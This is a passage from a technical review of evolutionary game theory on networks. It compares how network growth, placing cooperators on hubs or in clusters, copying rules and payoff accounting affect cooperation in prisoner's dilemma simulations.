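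The simulated networks had a similar structure. Defecting hubs were linked mainly to poorly connected cooperators, while cooperating hubs were linked to one another and to many poorly connected agents.

To separate the effect of the links from that of the strategies' positions, the researchers altered the finished networks in two ways. They first shuffled the links while keeping every agent's degree, and cooperation fell far below its level in the original network. Cooperation stayed high when they instead kept the links and reassigned the existing strategies at random. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues report in *Growing networks driven by the Evolutionary Prisoners's Dilemma game* that it even ended up higher than when they left the strategies where growth had put them.

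So growth by score produced a network that supports cooperation well, but it put defectors in some of the best positions. Someone running such a population might therefore help cooperation more by changing the strategy of a few hubs after growth than by adding links.

### Copying with mistakes and losses

The second 2009 model, which Poncela and colleagues built with Arne Traulsen, gave nearly the opposite result. Cooperation was fairly high during growth but decayed afterwards, and it did not recover when they restarted the finished network with random strategies. Cooperators in this model depended on the flow of newcomers, whereas in the 2008 model that flow mainly benefited defecting hubs.

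The new model keeps the three cooperating founders, the two links per newcomer and the even mix of strategies among newcomers. It differs in three ways:

- Agents copy under the Fermi rule, so they sometimes adopt the strategy of a neighbour that scored less.
- The donation game replaces the weak game, so a cooperator loses c for every defecting neighbour.
- An agent's chance of receiving a new link is proportional to e^(απ), where π is its score and α sets how strongly newcomers prefer high scores.

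Poncela and colleagues attribute the decay to the Fermi rule. The proof by Floría and colleagues requires that hubs never copy an agent with a lower score, and the Fermi rule allows such mistakes. If a hub compares itself with a defector that scored 20 less, it copies that defector 12 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, and once in about 22,000 times at β = 0.5. Even at β = 0.5, the chance that the hub copies the defector at least once in 10,000 such comparisons is more than one in three, and the simulations continued for 10,000 rounds after growth. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) supports this explanation, reporting that groups of players around hubs lose their stability when players can make mistakes.

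The 2008 paper adds some indirect support. Its results changed little when agents always copied a higher-scoring neighbour instead of doing so with some probability. That rule differs from proportional imitation in speed, but both prevent agents from copying a neighbour that scored less.

Mistakes affect defecting hubs too, so they do not by themselves explain why cooperation loses out. The payoffs probably also matter. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defecting hub with 100 neighbours, 20 of them cooperators, scores 60. If it cooperates by mistake, it still receives 60 but loses 100, so its score drops to −40 and it will almost certainly switch back. In the weak game with T = 1.5, the same mistake lowers its score only from 30 to 20, still far more than its poorly connected neighbours earn. A cooperating hub that defects by mistake immediately scores more in both games, which gives its neighbours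 a stronger reason to copy it.

Gomez Portillo's results also suggest that the Fermi rule is not enough on its own to cause decay. He used it with the donation game, and his networks became fully cooperative after growth stopped as long as r was above the threshold. But his runs for that test began with 5,000 cooperators in the best-connected positions, while Poncela and colleagues began theirs with three. None of these papers reports a test of the Fermi rule in the 2008 model with everything else unchanged, so we cannot tell how much of the decay the rule accounts for.

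The decay was also measured only at α = 0.1, a fairly weak preference for high scores. An agent that leads another by 20 points is then about 7 times as likely to receive a new link. At α = 1 it is nearly 500 million times as likely, so almost every newcomer attaches to the same few agents. To study this effect alone, Poncela and colleagues gave all agents the same payoff per link. Two of the three founders ended up linked to nearly everyone, and more than 99.9 per cent of agents had just two links.

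With α = 1 in the actual game, cooperation was much higher. At large values of r, it was close to 100 per cent even 10,000 rounds after growth had stopped. It could be high even at β = 0, when scores do not affect copying. A likely reason is that most newcomers had only founders to copy. The outcome in such a network depends heavily on how many agents around these few hubs cooperate at the start.

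### Fast growth and slow growth

In the same model, cooperation was highest when many agents joined between two rounds of copying. But Gomez Portillo found that fast growth makes cooperation harder and eventually impossible. The results differ mainly because half of the newcomers cooperate in the first model, while all of them defect in Gomez Portillo's.

If a cooperating founder gains 20 new neighbours and half of them cooperate, it receives 10b and loses 20c, so its score rises as long as r is above 2. If all 20 defect, it receives nothing and loses 20c.

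Poncela and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to estimate the ratio that cooperation needs at the very start of growth. Let N founders, all linked to one another, receive all the links from the first n newcomers. Each founder then has N − 1 founding neighbours and on average mn/N new ones, half of them cooperators. Its score is

b(N − 1 + mn/2N) − c(N − 1 + mn/N),

while a defecting newcomer scores mb. The founder is ahead if

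r > (N − 1 + mn/N) / (N − 1 − m + mn/2N).

Suppose m = 2 and ten newcomers arrive before the first update. If there are three founders, each has on average 5⅓ cooperating neighbours and 3⅓ defecting ones, and they need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 2.6. If there are ten, each has ten cooperating neighbours and one defecting one, and the ratio only needs to be above about 1.4.

The same arithmetic gives the ratio when every newcomer defects. The founder then gets no benefit from new cooperators, and the term mn/2N disappears from the denominator.

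| Founders | Arrivals before the first update | Ratio needed if half the newcomers cooperate | Ratio needed if all newcomers defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | none is enough |
| 3 | 10 | 2.6 | none is enough |
| 3 | 100 | 2.06 | none is enough |
| 10 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.71 | 4.14 |

According to the formula from Poncela and colleagues, more arrivals between updates make it easier for cooperation to spread at the start only if the founding group is very small. Their stated conclusion leaves out this limit. With m = 2, extra arrivals lower the required ratio if there are fewer than five founders, don't change it if there are exactly five, and raise it if there are more. Three founders have so few links to each other that they need the new cooperators to outscore a defector. Ten founders already have enough links, and the newcomers make their mix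 of neighbours less favourable.

The estimate holds only before any agent has copied another and while newcomers still attach only to founders. It also compares averages, so an unlucky founder could fall behind even when r is above the threshold. It therefore cannot replace the tests of the cooperative seed, which followed networks up to 10,000 agents.

Fast growth also raises the measured level of cooperation because the count includes new cooperators that have not yet had a chance to switch. If 100 agents join a network of 900 between two rounds, about 50 of them are cooperators. A count taken then includes them, even if most would soon copy a defector.

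The two groups of researchers also mean different things by fast growth. Gomez Portillo reports that his results hardly change if the population grows by at most 1 per cent between updates, and that cooperation becomes harder to sustain somewhere above that rate. With ten arrivals per update, a network grows by 10 per cent per update when it has 100 agents and by 1 per cent when it has 1,000. The networks that Poncela and colleagues grew to 1,000 agents therefore grew faster than 1 per cent per update throughout, and their networks of 4,000 agents did so until they reached 1,000.

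When a network grows very slowly, its outcome depends on what happens to the founders. In the 2008 model, results were similar for one, five, ten or twenty arrivals per update. With less than one arrival per update, cooperators and defectors no longer coexisted, and each network ended up with only one strategy. At that rate, a tiny network has time to settle before the next agent joins. If the first newcomer to join the three founders defects, it scores 2T while each founder scores 2. Defection then spreads to all four agents if no one else arrives in the meantime.

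A larger founding group can use the same pause to convert each defector before the next one arrives, which is why slow growth helps cooperation in Gomez Portillo's networks. Starnini and colleagues found that the outcome of the Stag Hunt also depended on the founders. When the network grew slowly, all of it ended up with whichever strategy won among the first few agents. At their usual faster pace, starting with ten cooperators instead of a mixed group of four led to full cooperation, even with payoffs that otherwise favoured defection.

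## Placing cooperators on the hubs compared with placing them elsewhere

Founders of a growing network can become its hubs by arriving early, but someone who takes over an existing network has to choose which agents to turn into cooperators. In most simulations, the hubs are a good choice. Cooperation can still fail when the chosen hubs are few or poorly linked to one another, and on some networks a closely connected group of ordinary agents does better.

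### How a cooperating hub beats a defecting one

In 2005 Santos and Pacheco found that cooperation does much better on scale-free networks than on networks where everyone has about the same number of neighbours. In their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth explain this using two linked hubs in such a network, each with many followers that have few links of their own. One hub cooperates, the other defects, and the followers start as a random mix of cooperators and defectors.

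Suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are linked, each has 100 followers with no other links, and half of each hub's followers cooperate. The agents play the weak game with T = 1.5. The cooperating hub scores 50, and the defecting hub scores 76.5 because it also exploits the other hub. Under proportional imitation, about half of the defecting hub's cooperating followers copy it after the first round, and about a third of the cooperating hub's defecting followers copy it. The defecting hub's score then falls to about 39 because it has fewer cooperators to exploit, while the cooperating hub's score rises to about 66 because more of its followers cooperate.

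The cooperating hub might switch to defecting only while it earns less than the other hub. It is unlikely to switch in that time because it looks at just one of its 101 neighbours each round, so it rarely looks at the other hub. Each follower, however, looks at its own hub every round. The mechanism therefore needs hubs with many followers.

Once its followers all defect, the defecting hub scores only 1.5, and it will eventually copy the other hub. Its followers keep defecting at first, because each scores 1.5 by exploiting the converted hub, which scores only 1 from its single cooperating neighbour. If the converted hub had links to two cooperating hubs, it would score 2, and its followers would begin to copy it. In this example, a converted hub needs more than T cooperating neighbours before its followers start to cooperate again, and those neighbours are most likely to be other hubs.

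Links between hubs also help to explain why cooperators did worse when Santos and colleagues shuffled the links. Cooperators dominated the original networks at every temptation up to 2, as long as being exploited brought no loss, but coexisted with defectors over part of that range on the shuffled networks. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) likewise found less cooperation on random scale-free networks than on networks grown by preferential attachment, though still more than on random networks without hubs.

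### The same number of cooperators in different places

Most of these simulations assign starting strategies at random, so they do not show how much it helps to choose where cooperators start. Brask and Brask (2019), in *Connected cooperators and Trojan horses*, tested this on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of ten links each. They made half of the agents cooperators and placed them at random, at random with a bias towards high degree, or in the better-connected half of the network.

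On scale-free networks, both ways of favouring well-connected agents raised the final share of cooperators at every level of temptation, and by almost the same amount, so an operator doesn't need an exact ranking of the agents. Favouring these agents didn't always work, though. In one run with T = 2 and the biased placement, cooperation fell from half of the population to almost nothing. On ordinary random networks, where most agents have close to the average number of links, placement made almost no difference.

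Brask and Brask then rewired the networks so that agents with similar degrees tended to link to each other. On the rewired random networks, giving cooperators the entire better-connected half now raised their final share towards 40 per cent, because few links remained through which defection could spread from the poorly connected part. With the biased placement the benefit disappeared, because some defectors, which Brask and Brask call Trojan horses, started inside the cooperators' part of the network and spread from there.

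Chen, Fu and Wang, in *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied both the number of cooperators and their positions. They used the weak game and the Fermi rule on networks of 3,000 agents, grown by preferential attachment with two links per newcomer. Starting with a small number of cooperators still led to a high level of cooperation when they were the best-connected agents. When at least the best-connected half of the agents started as defectors, cooperators died out at every level of temptation.

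The second result follows almost entirely from the way these networks grow. In a large network of this kind, half of the agents never gain a third link. Two such agents can't be neighbours, because the earlier one would have gained a third link when the later one attached to it. So if the better-connected half are all defectors, almost every cooperator has only defectors as neighbours and scores nothing. If the cooperators were the better-connected half instead, they would have many links to one another.

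### A few cooperators in a network of defectors

In *Hierarchical invasion of cooperation in complex networks*, Vilone, Capraro and Ramasco (2017) started with networks of 1,000 defectors and turned all agents of one chosen degree into cooperators. They used the weak game with T = 1.4, except that two defectors usually got 0.05 each instead of nothing. In the main version, an agent copied its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had scored more than the agent itself.

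The outcome depended on the degree (number of links) of the agents where cooperators started and on how links were distributed across the network. With a power-law exponent of 1.6, which makes degrees extremely unequal, cooperators took over most of the network when they started on the hubs, but rarely when they started on the many agents with two links. Hardly any cooperators remained when they started on agents with middling degrees. With an exponent of 2.7, cooperators did best when they started on agents with fairly high degrees. Starting them on the agents with the very highest degrees failed because there were so few of those agents. On networks where all agents had similar degrees, there were never more cooperators at the end than at the start.

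When cooperation spread, it mostly moved from agents with more links to agents with fewer. About 98 per cent of conversions to cooperation went in this direction when agents copied their best neighbour, and about 69 per cent did under proportional imitation. Some of this is expected, because in any network where agents have different numbers of links, an agent's neighbours have more links on average than the agent itself. In these networks they had about 1.6 times as many. But the agents that passed on cooperation had about seven times as many links as those that copied them under the best-neighbour rule, and nearly six times as many under proportional imitation.

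The researchers also held the number of starting cooperators fixed, on networks of 4,000 agents. Every run ended with either all agents cooperating or none. If a network has only two agents of a given high degree, cooperation that starts with those two will probably die out, but five or six agents of that degree are very likely to include a group, linked to each other, from which cooperation spreads to the whole network.

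A lone cooperator on a hub fails because it scores zero however many links it has, while each of its defecting neighbours scores at least 1.4. Two linked cooperators score 1 each, which is still less than a defecting neighbour scores. Three cooperators all linked to one another score 2 each, which beats a defector that is linked to one of them and has fewer than 12 other neighbours. But a defector linked to two of them scores 2.8 and beats them. Six cooperators all linked to one another score 5 each, which beats a defector that is linked to three of them and has fewer than 16 other neighbours.

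At the very start, then, a seed's score depends only on how many other seeds it is linked to. Its remaining links become useful later, when there is something worth copying. Hubs make good seeds partly because they are more likely to be linked to each other, but how likely depends on the network. If links are otherwise random, an agent of degree k has on average

k²P(k)/⟨k⟩

neighbours of the same degree, where P(k) is the share of agents with degree k and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. On a scale-free network with exponent γ, this number changes as k raised to the power 2 − γ. Tripling the chosen degree therefore raises it by about 55 per cent if γ is 1.6, and cuts it by more than half if γ is 2.7.

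Part of that difficulty arises because the experiment required the seeds to have exactly the same degree. A real operator could pick the twenty agents with the highest degrees, even if those degrees differed, and check whether they are linked to each other.

Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos describe the dynamics on such unequal networks as a coordination problem for the whole population, in which cooperation grows if enough agents cooperate and shrinks if too few do. The arrangement of the initial cooperators can matter even without hubs. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, proved this for one weak-selection rule on networks where all agents have the same degree. Placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the ratio r at which selection favours cooperation, although the effect fades on large networks.

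Three other studies tested hub seeds in different games, with mixed results:

- In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026), agents play in groups of two and three, and 5 per cent of them start as cooperators. With very unequal degrees, cooperation took over at a much lower ratio of benefit to cost when these agents were hubs than when they were the least connected.
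- *Asymmetric Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on BA Scale-Free Network* (2024) reports no significant effect. Giving one chosen strategy to the ten agents with the most links did not change the population's average payoff, and neither did giving it to ten random agents.
- Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, put just three cooperators on the hubs of a network of 2,500 agents, and about 80 per cent of the population ended up cooperating.

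Much of the 80 per cent figure may be due to the games the agents played, which were not all prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent had its own payoffs, drawn at random from four kinds of game, including one in which cooperating is simply the better choice. Agents could copy a neighbour's payoffs as well as its strategy. When payoffs never changed and any agent could meet any other, about half of the population cooperated, however many cooperated at the start.

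The results on less unequal networks also point that way. When agents considered payoff-based copying in only a tenth of their updates, cooperation stayed very high even on networks where the three seeds averaged about 20 links instead of 150. When they considered it in every update, cooperation fell as the hubs became smaller. The seeds' positions mattered in that version, but Sadekar and colleagues did not compare the hub seeds with three cooperators placed at random.

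### Hubs or a closed cluster

Networks grown by preferential attachment contain few triangles, in which two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other, whereas real networks usually contain many. According to *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, triangles and the boundaries between communities help sustain cooperation in real social networks, whose largest hubs are usually smaller than those in the model. Placing cooperators in a group of agents who mostly deal with one another might therefore work better than placing them at the hubs.

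Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, compared the two. He gave each agent a position on a circle, chosen so that agents close together on it are likely to be linked. Half of the population started as cooperators in every run, in one of three arrangements:

- at random positions;
- on agents drawn with probability proportional to degree, which favours the hubs;
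- on one continuous half of the circle, which forms a closed cluster.

He used the Fermi rule, varied both the temptation to defect and the loss from being exploited, and counted cooperation as sustained if it ended above 30 per cent.

On a map of 5,162 linked networks that make up part of the internet, placing cooperators on the hubs worked better than placing them in a cluster. At some payoffs only the hub placement sustained cooperation, and there were none at which only the cluster did. A collaboration network of 1,905 researchers gave the opposite result. The internet map has very unequal degrees, with an exponent of 2.1, and relatively few triangles. Degrees are much less unequal among the researchers, with an exponent of 3.9, and a researcher's co-authors have often worked with each other too.

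Kleineberg varied these two properties on artificial networks of 20,000 agents. He set the payoffs to T = 1.5 with a loss of 0.5, equivalent to the donation game with r = 3 in different units. Random placement always led to very little cooperation. Placing cooperators on the hubs led to a high level of cooperation if the degrees were unequal enough, and more triangles helped. On less unequal networks that were still scale-free, this placement did not stop defection from taking over.

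In a network of this size, the best-connected 1 per cent of agents hold roughly a quarter of all link ends if the exponent is 2.4, but only about a tenth if it is 2.9. In Kleineberg's examples, placing cooperators on the hubs worked better than placing them in clusters when the exponent was 2.4, and worse when it was 2.9.

A cluster survives because few of its links lead to defectors. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with five neighbours inside the cluster and one outside scores 15 − 6 = 9, while its defecting neighbour scores 3 if it has no other link into the cluster. If three of the agent's six links lead outside, it also scores only 3 and is much easier to convert. Hubs weaken a cluster this way because they have links all over the network. That is why very unequal degrees helped Kleineberg's hub placement but harmed his clusters.

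He estimates that a cluster is likely to survive if it has more than about 1,000 agents, if the network has many triangles (an average clustering coefficient above 0.5), and if the exponent is above 2.5. Several small clusters did worse than one large cluster with the same total number of cooperators. Cooperators who formed one connected group, but were chosen without regard to their positions on the circle, did as badly as those placed at random.

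None of these results test a small starting group of cooperators. On the largest networks, half of the population is 10,000 cooperators, and even the smallest cluster likely to survive is ten times as large as Gomez Portillo's founding group of 100. The hub placement also made many ordinary agents cooperators, along with the hubs.

Cooperators on the hubs could drive a network to a highly cooperative state. In the cluster runs, the share of cooperators levelled off near one half, where it started, so clustering mostly preserved the existing cooperators. This may be enough for an operator who wants to maintain good conduct in one part of a population, but it won't convert the rest.

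### Choosing the best seeds is a hard computation

An operator could search for the best group of seeds instead of following a rule such as "take the hubs". Trying every group is infeasible, because a network of 1,000 agents contains more than 10²³ different groups of ten. Computer scientists therefore ask whether a faster method always finds a good group.

Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2024), in *Seed Selection in the Heterogeneous Moran Process*, proved that no such shortcut exists in one related model, unless a large class of problems that experts believe to be intractable turns out to be easy. At each step, the model picks an agent with probability proportional to its fitness and copies that agent's type onto a random neighbour. Fitness depends on an agent's type and position, and the agents play no game with their neighbours.

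The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to decide whether some k sets from a collection together contain every element. Petsinis and colleagues build a network with one node per set and one per element. Each set node influences its own elements, and each element node influences all the sets. The new type is very fit on set nodes and very unfit on element nodes. If the seeds are sets that together cover every element, they convert all the element nodes and will almost certainly take over. If they miss an element, the old type survives there and will almost certainly win the set nodes back. Finding a winning group of seeds therefore means solving set cover, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

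Even an approximate answer is infeasible to find in general. It is just as hard to distinguish a network where some group of seeds will almost surely succeed from one where every group will almost surely fail.

Good placements are easier to find if the new type is at least as fit as the old one at every position. Finding the exact optimum is still hard, but a greedy method gives a group with at least 63 per cent of the best possible chance of taking over. It picks the best single seed, then the best second seed given the first, and so on. On four real networks of 242 to 793 agents, this method also beat simpler rules based on the agents' positions.

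This guarantee doesn't apply to cooperators placed among defectors, because it requires diminishing returns, meaning that each extra seed adds no more to the chance of success than it would have added to a smaller group. In the invasions simulated by Vilone and colleagues, the first hub adds practically nothing, while a later one can decide the outcome. A greedy search that starts with the best single seed would have little basis for choosing it, because almost every seed fails on its own. Simulating whole groups of linked agents and comparing them would make more sense.

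The proof of hardness also does not apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma on a network, where an agent's fitness depends on what its neighbours do. Petsinis and colleagues leave the question of hardness open even for the standard version of their own process, in which position does not affect fitness.

The simple degree-based rule in their experiments picks the agents with the *fewest* links, the reverse of the rule discussed so far. In an overwriting process where both types are equally fit and links run both ways, a seed's chance of taking over is inversely proportional to its degree, because neighbours overwrite a hub more often than an agent with few links. An operator therefore needs to know how strategies spread in a population before using its hubs as seeds.

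### When hubs are the better choice

Vilone and colleagues, and also Chen, Fu and Wang, tested small initial groups of cooperators in games where a cooperator loses nothing when a neighbour exploits it. But in the donation game, a hub that starts cooperating among defectors gives up some of its payoff for each of them from the first round.

Take a seed with k links, h of them to other seeds, in a network where everyone else defects. It scores bh − ck. A defector linked to one seed scores b, so the seed is ahead only if

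r > k/(h − 1).

The table shows the ratio r needed when every seed is linked to all the other seeds and to a given number of defectors.

| Number of linked seeds | 1 outside link each | 20 outside links each | 100 outside links each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 8 | 34.7 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

Ten large hubs in a network of defectors would thus need a benefit more than 13 times the cost. Ten agents who deal almost only with each other need only a very small benefit relative to the cost, but they have few neighbours who could copy them. The calculation covers only the first round, and a defector linked to several seeds would be harder to beat.

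Keeping cooperation going from the start of a growing network is far easier than introducing it after defection has taken hold, even with the same agents on the same hubs, because the founders' defecting neighbours arrive one by one.

Starting with half the population as cooperators also removes most of the problem. If 50 of a hub's 100 neighbours cooperate and r is 3, the hub scores 150 − 100 = 50, far more than any poorly connected defector can score. Kleineberg's hubs started in roughly this position.

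Hubs are therefore the better place for cooperators when a few agents hold a large share of all links and the chosen hubs are linked to one another. Cooperators on hubs also need enough cooperating neighbours to make up for what they lose by helping the rest, unless they lose nothing when exploited. Agents must also copy neighbours with high total scores, because the advantage of hubs largely disappears when scores are averaged per link or hardly affect copying.

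If the hubs lack only enough cooperating neighbours, an operator can convert some of their neighbours as well. At r = 3, a hub with 100 links needs 35 cooperating neighbours to outscore a defector that exploits only that hub. If degrees are fairly equal or the hubs are scattered, a large group with few outside links is the safer choice, though cooperation may never spread beyond the group.

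## How copying rules and payoff accounting change the influence of a hub

In most of the simulations so far, agents choose whom to copy, and a hub's score is its total earnings across all its links. Both assumptions favour hubs. If agents instead pass their strategies to their neighbours, or compare average earnings per link, a hub can be one of the worst places for a cooperator to start.

### Copying a neighbour or overwriting one

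Sood and colleagues compared two processes in which scores play no role. Under imitation, a randomly chosen agent adopts a random neighbour's strategy. Under overwriting, a randomly chosen agent replaces a random neighbour's strategy with its own. Both processes run until all agents have the same strategy.

Both processes have a simple solution, because each leaves a weighted count of the cooperators unchanged on average. Take a link between a cooperator with degree k₁ and a defector with degree k₂ in a network of N agents. Under imitation, at each step:

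- the cooperator copies the defector with probability 1/(Nk₁), since it has to be the agent that acts (1/N) and has to look at this neighbour (1/k₁);
- the defector copies the cooperator with probability 1/(Nk₂).

If we count each cooperator once for every link it has, the count falls by k₁ when the cooperator switches and rises by k₂ when the defector does. Each change multiplied by its probability is 1/N in size, so the two cancel. Under overwriting, the sender picks the neighbour, so the two probabilities are swapped, and the sum of 1/k over all cooperators stays constant on average instead.

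When the process ends, the count is either zero or the total for the whole network. The chance that cooperators take over therefore equals the share of the total that they hold at the start:

- under imitation, the sum of k over the cooperators divided by the sum of k over all agents;
- under overwriting, the sum of 1/k over the cooperators divided by the sum of 1/k over all agents.

A single cooperator's chance is thus proportional to k under imitation and to 1/k under overwriting.

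Suppose a hub is linked to ten leaves that have no other links, and only the hub cooperates. Cooperation takes over the network with probability 10/(10 + 10) = 1/2 under imitation and 0.1/(0.1 + 10) = 1/101 under overwriting. If the only cooperator were on a leaf instead, the probability would be 1/20 under imitation and 10/101 under overwriting.

The first step explains the difference. With probability 10/11, the first agent to act is a leaf. Under imitation, this leaf copies the hub and becomes a cooperator. Under overwriting, it turns the hub into a defector, leaving no cooperators.

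The same formulas apply to groups. In the network of 10,000 agents described earlier, the 100 founders hold 10 per cent of all link ends. If scores did not matter, they would have a 10 per cent chance of taking over under imitation, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance under overwriting. A group of 100 agents chosen at random would have a 1 per cent chance on average under either rule.

Hubs also affect how long everyone takes to agree. Under imitation, this time grows more slowly than the population if the power-law exponent is below 3, whereas under overwriting it grows in proportion to the population for any exponent above 2.

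The hub's chance under overwriting is low partly because a sender is assumed to reach only one neighbour at a time. If the hub of the star could overwrite all ten leaves at once, it would win whenever it acted first. Its chance would then rise from 1/101 to 1/11, which is still far below the 1/2 it has under imitation.

Antal, Redner and Sood found the same dependence on degree when one strategy has a small, constant advantage (*Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*). Cooperators don't have a constant advantage, because their scores depend on their neighbours. In the donation game, overwriting is bad for cooperation even without hubs. Chen and colleagues proved that when all agents have the same degree and those with higher scores are more likely to be senders, weak selection never raises the cooperators' chance of taking over, wherever they start. A likely reason is that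 cooperators help their neighbours, which then become more likely to overwrite them.

Cooperation can do better in the same networks if a random agent replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, preferring neighbours that score well. A cooperator then competes with that agent's other neighbours, most of which it has not helped. On large networks, selection favours cooperation under this rule if r is above k. The proof about overwriting does not cover networks with hubs, so unequal degrees could still make cooperation succeed under overwriting, but this remains an open question.

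### Totals and averages

Even when agents choose whom to copy, a hub's influence depends on how they compare scores. Adding up scores favours hubs only if the average encounter brings a gain, as Masuda points out in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*.

Take the founder from the first example, with 40 neighbours of whom 30 cooperate, and the new defector with two cooperating neighbours. With b = 3 and c = 1, the comparison depends heavily on the accounting:

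| How agents count scores | Founder | New defector |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all links | 50 | 6 |
| Average per link | 1.25 | 3 |
| Total, minus a running cost of 0.5 per link | 30 | 5 |
| Total, minus a running cost of 1.5 per link | −10 | 3 |
| Total, capped at the income from 10 links | 12.5 | 6 |
| Total, capped at the income from 4 links | 5 | 6 |

When payoffs are averaged over links, the number of links doesn't affect an agent's score. If a fraction x of its neighbours cooperate, an agent scores xb − c by cooperating and xb by defecting. A cooperator therefore outscores a defector only if its fraction of cooperating neighbours exceeds the defector's by more than 1/r, or a third at r = 3. No cooperator can outscore a defector whose neighbours all cooperate, however many links the cooperator has.

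Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved gradually from totals to averages. They gave each agent the score

α × total + (1 − α) × average,

and varied α between 0 and 1. In the example above, the founder stays ahead of the new defector as long as α is above about 0.04, so even a small weight on the total is enough.

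Their simulations used the weak game on scale-free networks with an average of four links per agent, and half of the agents cooperated at the start. With total payoffs, cooperators dominated at every temptation T up to 2. With average payoffs, they practically died out above T = 1.2, much as on networks where all agents have the same number of links. Cooperation declined steadily as the accounting shifted from totals to averages. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) also reports an intermediate level of cooperation for a different compromise between the two.

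Despite this decline, most hubs kept cooperating until α was very close to 0. Strategies continued to spread from well-connected agents to others, and the direction reversed only with pure averages. But hubs switched strategy more often as α fell. Well-connected agents almost never switched with totals, while near pure averages a cooperating hub often defected before it had converted its neighbours.

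A stable hub can also delay cooperation if it defects. In one run with total payoffs and T = 1.5, the last defecting hub kept defecting for about 16,000 rounds. After it switched to cooperating, its followers soon did too, and the overall level of cooperation jumped.

When cooperators are rare at the start, the effect of additional links depends on whether agents' payoffs are totaled or averaged. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with 5,000 defectors and let agents occasionally switch strategy at random. As the average degree rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell with totals but rose with averages. They explain that under totals, having few links helps a new cooperator because it meets fewer defectors. Under averages, more links make a rare cluster of cooperators more likely to connect to other cooperators. Cooperation then spread mainly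 from poorly connected agents.

Cooperation was much harder to sustain in the donation game under both methods. It survived only at high ratios, around r = 11 and above, compared with about 3 in Gomez Portillo's growing networks. Besides using different accounting, the growing networks begin with cooperators in the best positions and have no random switches.

### Running costs and limits on income

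A running cost for each link can turn a hub's many links into a burden. Masuda subtracted a cost h per link from the payoffs of the weak game, whether the agent cooperated or not. The scale-free networks had 5,000 agents with eight links each on average, and half of them cooperated at the start. The effect went through three stages:

- Below h = 0.24, agents with more links earned more, and hubs spread cooperation as in earlier studies.
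- Between 0.24 and about 2, agents with more links earned less. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks still had more cooperators than networks with equal degrees, but only for temptations up to 1.4. At h = 1, this advantage was gone.
- Above about 2, hubs followed their poorly connected neighbours, which lost less because they had fewer links. These neighbours could keep their initial strategies for more than 300,000 rounds.

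Running costs made no difference on networks where all agents had the same degree, because everyone paid the same amount. Masuda found the same pattern in the donation game.

In the donation game, a cooperator earns xb − c − h per link on average, where x is the share of its neighbours that cooperate. If this is negative, each additional link lowers its total payoff. With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 1, a cooperating hub's payoff is negative unless at least two thirds of its neighbours cooperate. In the table's example, the founder earns less than the new defector once h exceeds about 1.16.

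A cap on income does less harm, provided it is not too low. In *Building Cooperative Networks*, Gomez Portillo gave every agent with more than K links K times its average payoff per link. Setting K to 1 amounts to using average payoffs, and setting it very high amounts to using total payoffs. He set r at 2.8 and let links form one at a time. Cooperation failed below a critical value of K and prevailed above it. This threshold did not depend on network size and hardly depended on the average number of links.

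The scores suggest why the cap can be fairly low. A cooperating hub with more than K links earns K(xb − c), and a defector with m links, all to cooperators, earns mb. The hub is ahead if

K > mr/(xr − 1).

For r = 2.8 and a newcomer with one link, K must be above 1.6 if all the hub's neighbours cooperate, and above 2.5 if three quarters do. Both thresholds are higher if the defector has gained more links before it switches. With K = 1, no ratio is high enough. Founders therefore need some extra income from extra links, but that income doesn't have to keep growing as they become very large hubs.

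A cooperator's total cost may also be limited. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) compared cooperators that pay c for each neighbour with cooperators that spend a fixed total of c and divide a fixed benefit b among their neighbours. They assumed weak selection, so an agent that updates has only a slight preference for copying high-scoring neighbours.

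If cooperators contribute a fixed amount for each neighbour, selection favours cooperation when r exceeds the average degree. If they contribute the same total however many neighbours they have, r only has to exceed the harmonic mean of the degrees, which is lower whenever degrees are unequal. On a large network grown by preferential attachment with m = 4, the average is 8 and the harmonic mean is about 5.7. Li and colleagues also found that when degrees are more unequal, scores influence the outcome less and chance influences it more.

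### Hubs that change their strategy less often

When agents compare total payoffs, hubs rarely switch strategies because few neighbours outscore them. Comparing average payoffs removes this protection, but a hub could also be stable because it reconsiders its strategy less often than other agents do.

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, tested this with averaged payoffs and weak selection. They placed a single cooperator at random among about 100 agents, who had six links each on average. An agent that updated always copied the strategy of one neighbour, slightly favouring those with higher payoffs. They then found the ratio r at which the cooperator's chance of taking over rose above 1 in N, its chance if payoffs had no effect.

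The comparison covered a lattice, a small-world network (mostly local links plus some long-distance ones), a random network and a scale-free network. When all agents updated equally often, the scale-free network needed the highest ratio and the lattice the lowest. When agents updated at a rate of 1/k, where k is an agent's number of links, the order reversed, and the scale-free network needed a ratio below the average degree of 6. When agents updated at a rate of k, so that hubs updated more often than others, the scale-free network did even worse than with equal rates.

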